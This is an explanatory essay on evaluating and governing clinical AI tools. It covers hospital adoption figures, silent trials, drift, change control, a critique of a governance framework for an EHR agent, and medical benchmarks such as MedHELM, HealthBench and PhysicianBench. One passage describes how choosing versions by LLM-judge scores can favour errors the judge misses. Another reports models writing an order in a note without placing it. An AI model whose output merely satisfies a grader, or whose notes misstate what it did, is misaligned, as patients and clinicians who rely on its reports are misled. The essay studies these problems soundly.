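# Governing AI in healthcare: what benchmark suites, physician-written rubrics and prospective trials leave uncovered

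## What it means to evaluate and to govern a clinical AI tool

A clinical AI tool is software that uses an AI model to inform, document or carry out part of a patient's care. Some tools use predictive models, which use patterns in past patients' data to estimate how likely an event is, such as a return to hospital within a month. Others use generative models, which produce new text, images or sound. The generative models that matter most in medicine are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large collections of text and can write answers, summaries and notes. Hospitals have had predictive models in some form for decades, but generative models arrived only after late 2022.

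A hospital or clinic that wants to use such a tool has to find out how well it works and then keep it working. Evaluation measures how well a given version of the tool performs at a given time. Governance is the continuing work of deciding whether and how to use the tool, monitoring it, changing it and taking responsibility for it.

### Kinds of tool

A predictive model on a hospital ward might recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert a nurse when the risk passes a set level. Its output is a number or an alarm, which the hospital can later compare with what happened to the patient.

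An ambient scribe is an AI tool that drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. For example, a woman describes three weeks of knee pain, the doctor examines her knee, and a draft is on the screen by the time the patient leaves. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft and sign it.

Clinical decision support gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient, for instance that a new prescription is risky because the patient has weak kidneys. It can run on either kind of model.

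Often no clinician reads a patient-facing chatbot's answer before the patient acts on it. For example, someone whose new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy might ask at midnight whether she can wait until morning to seek care.

An agent takes actions in the patient's record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe one such agent, Hyperscribe, in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. It starts from the same audio as a scribe but turns it into commands inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and orders. One command adds a condition to the patient's list of problems, and another creates a medication order. One clinician complained that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, Hyperscribe attributed them to her. The doctor would have to catch that error in a draft note, but if it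 were saved as a structured entry, it could stay in her record from visit to visit.

The boundaries are loose, as Hyperscribe shows, and they don't settle which tools the law treats as medical devices.

### How widely hospitals and physicians use them

These tools quickly went from uncommon to ordinary in US hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey and found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI inside their health records and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Adoption then exceeded those plans. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey, which 2,203 hospitals answered, and put the share at 61%. It also reports a figure of 77%, but that includes generative AI running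 outside the health record, so 61% is the closer match for the 2024 number.

In 2025, 73% of hospitals used ambient documentation, 70% used models that predict inpatients' health or risks, 54% used AI for decision support and 32% had a patient-facing chatbot. The questionnaire had no separate entry for agents.

The usual source on physicians' use of AI is the annual survey by the American Medical Association (AMA). In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents reported at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives 81%, but that includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is the better number for actual use. The 72% also needs some care, because the AMA lengthened its list of possible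 uses from 15 to 17 in 2026, which gave respondents more chances to say yes.

Nearly three-quarters of hospitals have ambient documentation, yet only 28% of the physicians in the AMA survey used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes. Many of those physicians work outside hospitals, which explains part of the gap. The rest probably arises because a hospital can answer yes in the hospital survey even if only a handful of its doctors have the tool.

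Adopting a model also does not mean that a hospital checks it. Everson and colleagues found that 46.7% of hospitals using predictive models in 2024 did three things for most or all of their models: tested them for accuracy on local data, tested them for bias, and monitored them after launch. About a third did none of these for most of their models. These figures cover predictive AI, where the methods are older and the outputs are easier to check.

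### One tool from selection to retirement

Shah and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which tests a tool at one point in time, from governance, which continues as the tool and its setting change. A good result applies only to the version tested, and the tool may get worse after a model update, an unfamiliar kind of case or a change in how the clinic works. Four of the nine authors work for Canvas Medical, which develops Hyperscribe, so they have a commercial interest, but the distinction holds without reference to that product. It is easiest to see by following one tool through its lifecycle of selection, local testing, launch, monitoring, updating, and suspension or retirement.

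Suppose a clinic with eight clinicians is considering a decision-support tool. During a visit, the tool processes the chart and the draft plan and displays a warning when something looks unsafe or missing. If a clinician starts to order ibuprofen for a 70-year-old man with a sore shoulder and chronic kidney disease, a warning should appear, because ibuprofen can damage weak kidneys further. AI Consult, which clinicians in Kenya have used, does a similar job.

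When the clinic selects a tool, it has several products to compare and no local data on any of them. It can consult results from a benchmark suite, a fixed collection of test tasks that evaluators use to score and compare models. A computer can mark the tasks that have one right answer. Advice about the man's shoulder can be good or bad in several ways at once, so evaluators score it with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one answer or clinical note. Physicians might write three criteria for this case: the advice mentions the danger to his kidneys (5 points), proposes a safer painkiller (3 points) and recommends checking his latest kidney test (2 points). Advice that meets the first and last criteria earns 7 points out of 10, or 70%.

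Physicians can't score thousands of answers this way at a reasonable cost, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Several judges together form a jury. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a sample of the judge's scores with human reviewers' scores. It also describes a judge from a different model family from the model being scored as preferable, since LLM judges can favour output from their own family.

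The clinic still has to decide what it wants the tool for. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), a review of legal and ethical problems in that specialty, recommends starting governance before the purchase, when a committee should define acceptable uses, classify the clinical risk and name the people accountable for the tool. In a clinic of eight, the committee may be only two people, but someone has to be responsible for the decision.

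Next, the clinic tests the tool locally in a silent trial, running it on live patient data without showing its output to those giving care. The man with the sore shoulder therefore gets the same care he would have had without the tool. Silent trials are also called shadow trials or silent evaluations (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). The software might store its warnings for a month, for example, and two physicians would then compare them with the problems they think it should have flagged.

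*The silent trial* (2022) shows why a clinic might run a silent trial. The model it describes predicted obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. Its performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen infant with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen infant without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on live patients. The researchers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney had the blockage and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. The development score did not reveal the problem, though this is a single model and most will not do so badly.

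At launch clinicians begin to see the warnings, so the clinic is also testing how they respond. They may follow a warning, ignore it, or stop reading warnings altogether within weeks. A prospective trial, which researchers plan in advance, can measure the effect by following patients or clinicians as care with and without the tool takes place. If each patient is randomized separately, a clinician who sees the kidney warning for one patient may remember it when treating the next, who is supposed to get care without the tool. Cluster randomization addresses this by assigning whole groups, such as all of one clinician's patients, to one arm of the trial.

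Once the tool is in routine use, monitoring has to detect drift, a change in performance caused by changes in patients, practice, data or the model. Drift can happen even when nobody has altered the tool. The clinic might take on the residents of a nearby nursing home, whose kidneys are on average much worse. A new guideline might change which painkillers count as safe. The laboratory might start reporting kidney results in a different format, so that the software no longer finds them and the warnings silently stop. *Validation is not enough* (2026), which tracked clinical AI systems over time, treats a successful validation as evidence that holds only under certain conditions and for a limited time.

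It is hard to say how often drift does real damage in clinics. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after development. They found 18 studies or reports. Radiology was overrepresented, and few of the studies monitored tools in live use. The search left out unpublished hospital reports and regulators' files, so more monitoring goes on than the journals show. Still, this is little evidence for tools that most American hospitals now have.

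The vendor then announces that a newer language model will replace the one inside the tool. The new version may well be better, but for the purposes of evaluation it is a different tool, and the clinic ran its silent trial on the old one. Change control is the set of rules for deciding which changes need testing and approval before release. A new colour for the warning box might need neither, while a new model goes back to local testing. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) lists the components of change control for a pathology department: a record of each version, a responsible person's approval, an audit trail and a plan for going back to the previous version.

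Some problems are too serious to wait for an update. If the warnings about kidneys stop, the clinic may need to switch the tool off that afternoon, and it will do so faster if it has already decided which failures justify that. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, lists explicit criteria for restriction, suspension or retirement among the recurring proposals in the literature, along with local validation and change control. The review presents this list as a synthesis of what others have proposed, which is weaker than evidence that clinics with such criteria have safer patients. A clinic may also retire a tool because the vendor drops it or the EHR acquires the same function, and must then make sure that nobody is still relying on warnings that no longer come.

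### Process measures and patient outcomes

At each of these stages the clinic has to choose what to count. A process measure describes the care, such as whether the note was accurate, the plan was sound, or the man with weak kidneys got a safer painkiller. A patient outcome describes what happened to his health, such as whether his kidneys held up or he was hospitalized. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality makes the same distinction for health care in general. Its *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* classifies the share of people who receive a mammogram or an immunization as a process measure, and the share of patients who die as a result of surgery as an outcome measure.

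Patients care about outcomes, and *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that developers should work backward from them, treating an AI tool like any other intervention that ought to improve health. The main difficulty is that bad outcomes can be too rare for a single clinic to detect an improvement. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visits a year, and in 200 of them a clinician orders a painkiller that the patient's kidneys may not tolerate. If 3% of those patients then have a kidney injury, that makes 6 injuries a year. A tool that halves the risky orders would reduce them from 200 to 100, which is easy to detect. Injuries would fall from 6 to 3, but they could change that much between two ordinary years without the tool.

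Outcomes also have multiple causes, and AHRQ points out that many are beyond the provider's control. McKinney and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off for trials of language models: the endpoints that are easiest to attribute to the tool tend to have less clinical meaning, while a measure such as mortality is clinically meaningful but harder to attribute.

How far a process measure can stand in for an outcome depends on what doctors already know about the link between them. Ibuprofen is known to be risky for people with weak kidneys, so fewer risky orders are decent evidence of benefit, at least if patients don't buy the drug at a pharmacy instead. It is much less certain that a better-written note improves anyone's health. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026) reviews software that identifies anatomy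 on screen during keyhole removal of the gallbladder, where the accident surgeons most want to avoid is a cut to the bile duct. The review treats gains in accuracy or workflow as a reason for further study, but not as evidence that fewer patients will be injured. Because major bile duct injury is rare, a definitive answer will, according to the review, probably require comparative studies across many hospitals and long follow-up.

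## The argument that each kind of evaluation covers only part of governance

In their April 2026 paper, Shah and colleagues credit benchmark suites, physician-written rubrics and prospective deployment trials with advancing the evaluation of clinical AI, but write that these contributions "address only one governance dimension". They add that no published framework governs a deployed clinical AI agent from end to end. If they are right, a hospital could have good results from all three kinds of evaluation and still lack much of what it needs to run the tool.

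### The four dimensions

Shah and colleagues divide governance into rubric validation, live clinician feedback, technical performance monitoring and cost tracking. In rubric validation, clinicians write scoring criteria for individual visits, and the developers check that these criteria rank good notes above bad ones. An LLM judge then uses the criteria to score each new version of the tool. Live feedback is comments clinicians type during or after real visits. Technical monitoring covers how long the software takes and how often it fails. Cost tracking covers clinicians' hours as well as computing.

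They want several evaluation channels because each misses some problems. One Hyperscribe user complained about having to resume a paused recording before stopping it. A rubric would never have revealed this because it scores the finished note. User comments do reveal such problems, but they arrive irregularly and concern different visits, so they are a poor way to compare two versions of the software. Rubrics are better for that because every version is tested on the same cases.

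A rule about changes links the four dimensions. A complaint, a slow response or a high bill can each prompt the developers to alter the tool, but the new version has to go through the full set of rubric cases before release. In practice, this gives rubric scores more weight than the other dimensions, which mostly suggest changes, because the scores largely determine which changes are released.

### Two readings of "one dimension"

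Shah and colleagues do not make clear whether each method covers a different dimension or all cover the same one. Their phrase "only one governance dimension" suggests a single shared dimension, presumably the quality of the tool's output. But their conclusion that earlier work addressed "individual governance dimensions in isolation" suggests different ones.

Prospective trials fit poorly under either reading. Benchmark suites and rubrics fit reasonably well under rubric validation, since both score output on a fixed set of cases. But a prospective trial can measure patient outcomes, such as whether fewer patients end up in hospital, and none of the four dimensions includes those outcomes. Such a trial therefore covers either no dimension or a fifth that the scheme lacks.

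The omission makes more sense for the product the scheme came from. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same tool, limits its machine-written rubrics to how faithfully a note records the visit, on the grounds that Hyperscribe documents care and does not diagnose. The paper lists as limitations that its method does not assess later outcomes of care or the quality of clinical reasoning. Leaving these out is defensible for a note, less so for a tool that also prepares medication orders, and a serious gap for decision support. The clinic with the kidney warnings could have high rubric scores, satisfied clinicians, fast software and low costs without knowing whether the warnings had protected any patient's kidneys.

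### The works cited for the claim

Shah and colleagues cite four works for the sentence about benchmark suites, rubrics and trials, and none of them is a prospective trial:

- Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, an earlier version of the cited article, compared LLM judges with seven human evaluators on existing summaries of patients' records.
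- HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses physicians' criteria to score chatbot answers to health questions.
- Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people judged the output of language models, and proposed a procedure for doing this better.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, built a scribe and scored it on recordings of 40 real visits. Its notes were fluent but weaker on factual accuracy and on capturing new medications.

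This looks more like careless referencing than ignorance of the trials. Shah and colleagues cite the study of AI Consult in Kenyan primary care in a very similar passage of the companion paper. A later section of the governance paper also discusses scribe trials, including a randomized comparison of two products among 238 physicians. The objection there is that such trials measured efficiency and noted inaccuracies, but had no systematic way to characterize or fix them. That is more specific than the one-dimension claim, and I find it hard to see how the broader claim improves on it.

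 A trial can show that doctors finish their notes sooner while nobody counts the errors in them.

The claim that each kind of evaluation covers only one dimension is also too strong if taken literally. MedHELM, a benchmark suite for medical tasks, estimates what models cost to run, and the first Kenyan study of AI Consult included user feedback and safety reports. Croxford and colleagues also report costs. Their best judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per evaluation, while a human took roughly ten minutes. Shah and colleagues report much the same kind of cost, which comes from building and running the tests.

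Shah and colleagues could reply that governance depends on connecting the parts, however many dimensions are covered. A complaint in October should lead to a change in November, someone should test the change before release, and the developers should then see whether the complaints stop. A one-off cost estimate or user survey from someone else's study doesn't manage anything. This is a better argument than the sentence about dimensions, and MedHELM and the Kenyan study don't refute it. But it depends more on the second claim, that nobody had published such a connected system before.

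### Whether the connected system is new

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (January 2026) proposes a five-layer framework for hospitals where agents have multiplied across departments, with unclear accountability and permissions that outlast their purpose. Incidents were 56–63% lower than with no governance, but only in a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a computer model many times with random inputs, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. The framework is an obvious candidate for an earlier system, but it doesn't refute the claim, which concerns deployed agents.

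Work on medical imaging comes closer. A 2026 report by Cook and colleagues, one of the 18 studies in the review by El Arab and colleagues, tracked how much staff used an AI system, where images were misrouted, what failed technically and what users thought. The responses it describes include adding routing rules and replacing a model. This covers much of the loop, but without clinician-written rubrics, and the software reads images instead of acting in the chart. Shah and colleagues can probably claim as new only a loop of this kind around a language-model agent, with rubric scores controlling releases, which is narrower than "end-to-end governance".

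Their broader complaint about the literature has better support. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* summarizes a 2024 review by Khan and colleagues of 25 frameworks for putting clinical AI into use. Planning appeared in 84% of the frameworks, evaluation in 60%, integration into clinical work in 52%, and improvement after deployment in only 24% (six frameworks). So guidance on the later stages exists, but it is much less common.

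Connecting the dimensions also creates a new problem. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an LLM judge's scores determine which version goes live, the judge shapes the system as well as measuring it. Selection then favours whatever errors the judge overlooks. In the paper's example, a scribe omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, the note can pass, and a team that keeps choosing the highest-scoring version may make such omissions more common.

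Hyperscribe's release rule is open to this objection because an LLM judge scored seven successive versions on the same 823 cases. Clinicians wrote many of the rubrics, but this helps only with errors they thought to include. Live feedback is a separate check, although it comes after release and depends on a busy clinician noticing that something is missing.

### What each kind of study can support

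El Arab and colleagues instead ask what a reader may infer from each type of study in the same literature, and they distinguish six kinds of inference.

| Kind of inference | Typical study | What it can support | What it cannot establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-stage | Test on the developers' own past data | How the model performs at first | Performance elsewhere, or safety in routine use |
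| Transportability | Test at other sites or on later patients | Whether performance varies by place or time | Safety in routine use |
| Bridge-phase | Silent trial | How the tool behaves locally on live data | How clinicians and the tool affect each other |
| Direct operational monitoring | Surveillance of a tool in use | That monitoring can pick up problems in practice | That one way of monitoring leads to better outcomes than another |
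| Methodological monitoring | Simulation, or a test of methods for detecting drift | Which signals might matter and why monitoring may fail | Whether the method works in live care |
| Contextual implementation and governance | Study of a hospital's readiness or organization | Which conditions help or hinder oversight | Whether a particular tool is safe |

They describe this as an aid to interpretation, not a ranking of study quality, and nobody has validated it. It is meant to prevent "rhetorical overcompression", their term for citing very different studies together as if they all supported the same claim about deployment. With the model for infants' kidneys, the good result was development-stage evidence and the bad one came from a silent trial, so a vendor who cited both as "clinical validation" would hide the most important fact about the model. Shah and colleagues also group very different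 studies together, but to criticize them, finding the same shortcoming in a test of LLM judges, a benchmark, a literature review and a trial of scribe software on recordings.

In this scheme, Hyperscribe's rubric scores are closest to development-stage evidence, since most of the cases came from visits recorded on the company's own platform. The clinicians' comments are direct operational monitoring. Shah and colleagues conclude that continuous governance is "both achievable and effective". The comments and the fixes that followed are decent evidence that it is achievable, at least for one developer with one product. But the study did not compare these clinics with others that governed the tool some other way, which it would need to do to show that continuous governance is effective.

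Like the four dimensions, El Arab and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for evidence that a tool benefits patients, and it has no row for randomized trials that test whether a tool improves their health. El Arab and colleagues found no prospective interventional trials among their 18 studies, and they treat trials of AI tools as a separate literature with a somewhat different question, which is reasonable for a review of monitoring.

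*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* uses three broader categories. Conceptual readiness means having principles, reporting standards and governance models. Deployment-proximal readiness comes from silent trials, local validation and similar work shortly before launch. Operational trustworthiness requires evidence from a tool in routine use over time. A hospital with an AI policy and a successful silent trial has the first two but still knows little about how the tool will perform next year. The paper's first three authors also wrote the review by El Arab and colleagues, so the agreement between the two reviews is not independent confirmation.

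### The decisions and what each one requires

A governing body usually starts with a decision and has to work out what evidence would settle it. The proposals collected in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* also include monitoring targets fixed in advance and procedures for escalating problems. For the clinic with the kidney warnings, the proposals bear on decisions to select, adapt, launch, expand, update, suspend or retire the tool.

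To select a tool, the clinic needs to know how well each product does the intended job, what it costs, and whether the developers tested it on similar patients. The last point can be hard to find out. In a 2024 review of 692 summaries of safety and effectiveness from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Muralidharan and colleagues found that 81.6% did not report patients' ages. A clinic with many patients over 70 would want to know those ages before buying software that warns about kidney problems.

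Adapting the tool means changing its settings, instructions or alert thresholds to suit local work. The clinic needs to know how its patients, data and habits differ from those in the original tests, and whether the altered version still performs well. In a 2025 review of radiology, de Almeida and colleagues caution that further training on local data can improve a model at one site while making it worse at another.

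Before launch, the clinic needs the results of its silent trial and a plan for finding out how clinicians respond to the warnings, which a silent trial can't show. It also needs a named person to watch the results and a date to review them. Before the first warning appears, someone should record how often clinicians order risky painkillers, because that baseline will be much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

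Expansion can mean a second site, a new group of patients or a new use. Success among eight clinicians who chose the tool is weak evidence that it will work for colleagues who are required to use it. Richter and colleagues argued in 2025 that models built on adult data may work poorly for children and need separate validation and local calibration for them. The clinic therefore needs separate results for any new group of patients, because an average over all patients could hide a failure in the smaller group.

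An evaluation of an update should check whether the new version is better than the one it would replace and whether it is worse for anyone. When the change was based on a judge's scores, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the two versions on cases not used in development, with acceptance criteria set beforehand and assessors who don't know which version they are scoring. The amount of evidence should depend on the possible harm, the number of patients affected, the degree of clinician oversight and how quickly the clinic can reverse the change. A narrow, low-risk change might need only this comparison and a monitored release, but a broad, risky change that is hard to undo needs a prospective evaluation in the intended workflow.

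A clinic often has to decide whether to suspend a tool before anyone knows the cause of the problem. It needs a threshold for stopping, a person with the authority to stop, and a way to deliver care without the tool. It also has to recognize when a tool that is working appears to be failing. El Arab and colleagues describe work by Kim and colleagues (2025) on feedback loops, in which staff act on a model's prediction and prevent the predicted event, so the prediction appears to have been wrong. If a tool predicts kidney injuries and clinicians then prevent half of them, its measured accuracy may fall, and a clinic that looked only at accuracy could switch off a working tool.

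Deciding whether to retire the tool means judging whether the clinic would now be better off with a replacement or with nothing. This requires knowing the tool's current benefit and cost, and estimating what care would be like without it, which may be hard after clinicians have relied on its warnings for three years. A drop in complaints may only mean that clinicians have stopped reading the warnings. Records of how often they open and follow them would help, as would withdrawing the tool from a few clinicians first and watching how their prescribing changes.

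## Choosing a model with benchmark suites

Benchmark results are often the first evidence a clinic sees about the models inside the products it is comparing. According to the survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks are valuable because they provide cheap, repeatable evidence about specific capabilities within a limited scope. For years that scope was mostly exams, such as MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. McKinney and colleagues note that such questions mainly test recall and often concern a single moment, whereas real clinical work proceeds in steps.

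MedHELM covers much more of what hospitals do. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that leading models already score about 99% on MedQA, which makes it nearly useless for telling them apart.

### How researchers built MedHELM

The work began with a taxonomy of the jobs a model might do in medicine. The team worked with a clinician to organize tasks from an earlier literature review into 5 categories, 21 subcategories and 98 tasks. Twenty-nine clinicians from 14 specialties then checked the taxonomy. They put 96.7% of the subcategories in the category the team had intended, rated the taxonomy's completeness at 4.2 out of 5 and left 107 comments. The taxonomy then grew to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. The categories are clinical decision support, note writing, patient communication, research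 assistance, and administration. The kidney warnings in the example clinic belong to decision support, under the subcategory of planning treatments, which includes screening for contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment).

The team then found or made at least one benchmark for each subcategory. It took 19 existing benchmarks, converted five medical datasets and created 13 new benchmarks, nearly all from health records. Sixteen of the 37 are public, seven require permission and 14 are private. Keeping benchmarks private protects patients and keeps the questions out of models' training data. Outside developers can still submit a model for the team to run on the private data.

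Each test item has a context, a prompt, a scoring method and usually a reference answer. In one benchmark, the context is a palliative care note about an 82-year-old woman with advanced pancreatic cancer. The prompt is a question about whether she is eligible for hospice care, and the only allowed answers are "A" for yes and "B" for no, so a computer can check for an exact match. Free-text answers can't be checked this way. For 13 benchmarks, each model in a jury of three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) rates the answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the score is the average of the nine ratings.

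### Win rates

To turn 37 benchmarks into one ranking, Bedi and colleagues compare every pair of models on every benchmark. The model with the higher score gets a win, and a tie counts as a win for both. A model's win rate is its number of wins divided by its number of comparisons. Here is an invented example with three models and three benchmarks:

| Model | Visit notes | Treatment plans | Billing codes | Average score | Wins | Win rate |
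|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| C | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0 of 6 | 0% |

Model A ranks first because it narrowly beats B on notes and treatment plans, even though B is twice as good at billing codes and has the better average. Model C never wins, but its notes are nearly as good as A's. The win rate also depends on which other models are in the table. Without C, A's rate would fall to 67% and B's to 33%.

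MedHELM's results show both effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher win rate than GPT-4o (63% against 58%) but a slightly lower average score (0.73 against 0.74). Win rates across the nine models ranged widely, from 23% to 66%, but average scores ranged only from 0.68 to 0.77.

### What MedHELM found

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking itself is history. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini shared first place. The differences between categories are more interesting:

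| Category | Benchmarks | Range of the nine models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Note writing | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Models also did badly at calculating medical values from patients' notes and at writing database queries, and none scored above 0.35 at assigning billing codes. Bedi and colleagues suggest that administrative work may use data that models had not seen in training.

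The scoring method probably explains part of the pattern too. The jury scored all six note-writing benchmarks, while a computer scored the administrative ones by comparing each answer with a reference. Juries can be generous, and the judges' average ratings for clarity were all above 4.7 out of 5. A 0.85 for notes and a 0.60 for administration are therefore not on the same scale. They don't show that a model is readier to write notes than to sort referrals, and it is safer to use the scores to compare models within a category.

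The jury's scores also have to agree with clinicians' ratings. To test this, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers on the same scales. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians, and averaged 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. *Reliability of DNA methylation measures using Illumina methylation BeadChip*, a study of laboratory tests, describes the ICC as the share of variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between the things measured. The rest is measurement error. Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.5 poor.

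Bedi and colleagues take the result as support for the jury, since it agreed with clinicians at least as well as they agreed with each other. But the comparison favours the jury because they compared its scores with the average of two or more clinicians, which is less noisy than one clinician's ratings, whereas the 0.43 comes from comparing individual clinicians. The jury's ICC of 0.47 also describes the reliability of two sets of scores averaged together. For a single set, it is roughly 0.47 ÷ (2 − 0.47), or 0.31. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference text, reached 0.44, so the jury's advantage over it on these 56 answers was small.

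All three jury members were also among the nine models tested, so they graded some of their own answers. The team tried seven juries and found the same best and worst models on 12 of 13 benchmarks. This makes it unlikely that one biased judge decided the ranking, though all the judges could still miss the same errors. *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, a guide to designing measurements, warns that reliability is not evidence of validity, because raters can agree while all measuring the wrong thing.

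### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in total, and GPT-4.1 judges which criteria each answer meets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's judgments matched doctors' judgments about as well as doctors matched each other.

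HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for the later GPT-5 thinking model, according to OpenAI. On a subset of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, the same models scored 88.7% and 95.7%, which leaves little room for improvement. Bedi and colleagues also object that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious answers. These may suit a chatbot that advises patients directly, but a doctor in the middle of a visit may want a two-line answer.

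HealthBench Professional (2026) is closer to that doctor's situation. In each of its 525 cases, a clinician is talking to a model, and the model has to write the next reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for each case, and the scoring adjusts for length because longer answers can otherwise gain points just by mentioning more.

By late 2026, the original HealthBench had become a weak way to choose between models. The InclusionMed Collaboration tested eight models of very different sizes on it (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The models' scores were so close together (a standard deviation of 4 points or less) that the group left HealthBench out of its index and used HealthBench Professional instead.

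### Benchmarks with a simulated health record

A tool that prepares orders has to carry out tasks in the record system as well as answer questions. *MedAgentBench* (2025) tested models on 300 tasks in a virtual record system with 100 patients, but most tasks took a single step, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sets longer tasks, adapted from 100 real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice through the record system. The model receives an instruction and a de-identified copy of the patient's record. It then has to search the record, reach a decision, place any orders and write a note, which takes 27 actions on average. The 100 tasks have 670 checkpoints. For some, a program checks the record for the right drug, dose and frequency, and for others an LLM judge scores the reasoning or the note.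 The model succeeds at a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

This strict rule is much of the reason the scores look low. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. It completed only 28% on each of three attempts, and that figure matters more for a tool that will face similar cases every day. By November, the ten leading models that the InclusionMed group tested passed 86% of the individual checkpoints on average but only 50% of the tasks, so a typical failure is mostly correct work with something missing.

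Omissions can still be serious. In one common failure, a model wrote the correct action in its note but never placed the order. Anyone who read only the note would think the patient was about to get the test.

Clinical reasoning accounts for 53% of all checkpoints, so one would expect it to account for roughly half of the failed ones if models failed every kind of checkpoint at the same rate. It does account for about half, and Liu and colleagues call it the main bottleneck for that reason. In the InclusionMed results, which give failure rates for each kind of checkpoint, the highest median rate was for carrying out actions (17.4%), compared with 12.8% for reasoning.

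Doctors also don't give complete instructions. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, built PhysAssistBench from real hospital records. In it, a doctor makes four requests in a row. The later ones use phrases like "given all this", so the model has to work out what the doctor means and whether to consult the record or ask the simulated patient. Du and colleagues found leading models still unreliable at this.

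Even these benchmarks can fail to measure how a model reached its answer. If a benchmark scores only the final diagnosis, an agent loses no points for ordering six scans to confirm an obvious one. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue for also assessing reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources.

### Scores in late 2026

The InclusionMed group chose four public benchmarks from 388 candidates and added a private benchmark of 312 difficult diagnostic cases. It ran 22 models on all five benchmarks and averaged each model's scores. The table shows the five models with the highest averages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

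| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Agency | Administration | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 25.3 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 22.2 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 25.3 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 58.7 | 36.1 | 16.0 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 58.3 | 35.4 | 14.2 | 40 |

"Agency" here means carrying out actions or producing finished work. The administration column comes from CHI-Bench, a set of 75 tasks in American healthcare operations, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The best models finished only about a quarter of them. On HealthBench Professional, the ten leading models were also weak at medical calculation, with a median score of 47.0, the lowest of six kinds of expertise. The highest was patient communication, at 69.1.

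The overall column is the least useful one for a clinic because it gives 22 computing tasks from medical research as much weight as 525 conversations with clinicians. The top model also differs by column, and the shifts are larger lower in the ranking. GPT-6 Luna, for example, came eighth in reasoning and twentieth in agency. Price varies even more than performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the same overall score, but a task cost $4.12 on average with Fable and $1.68 with Opus.

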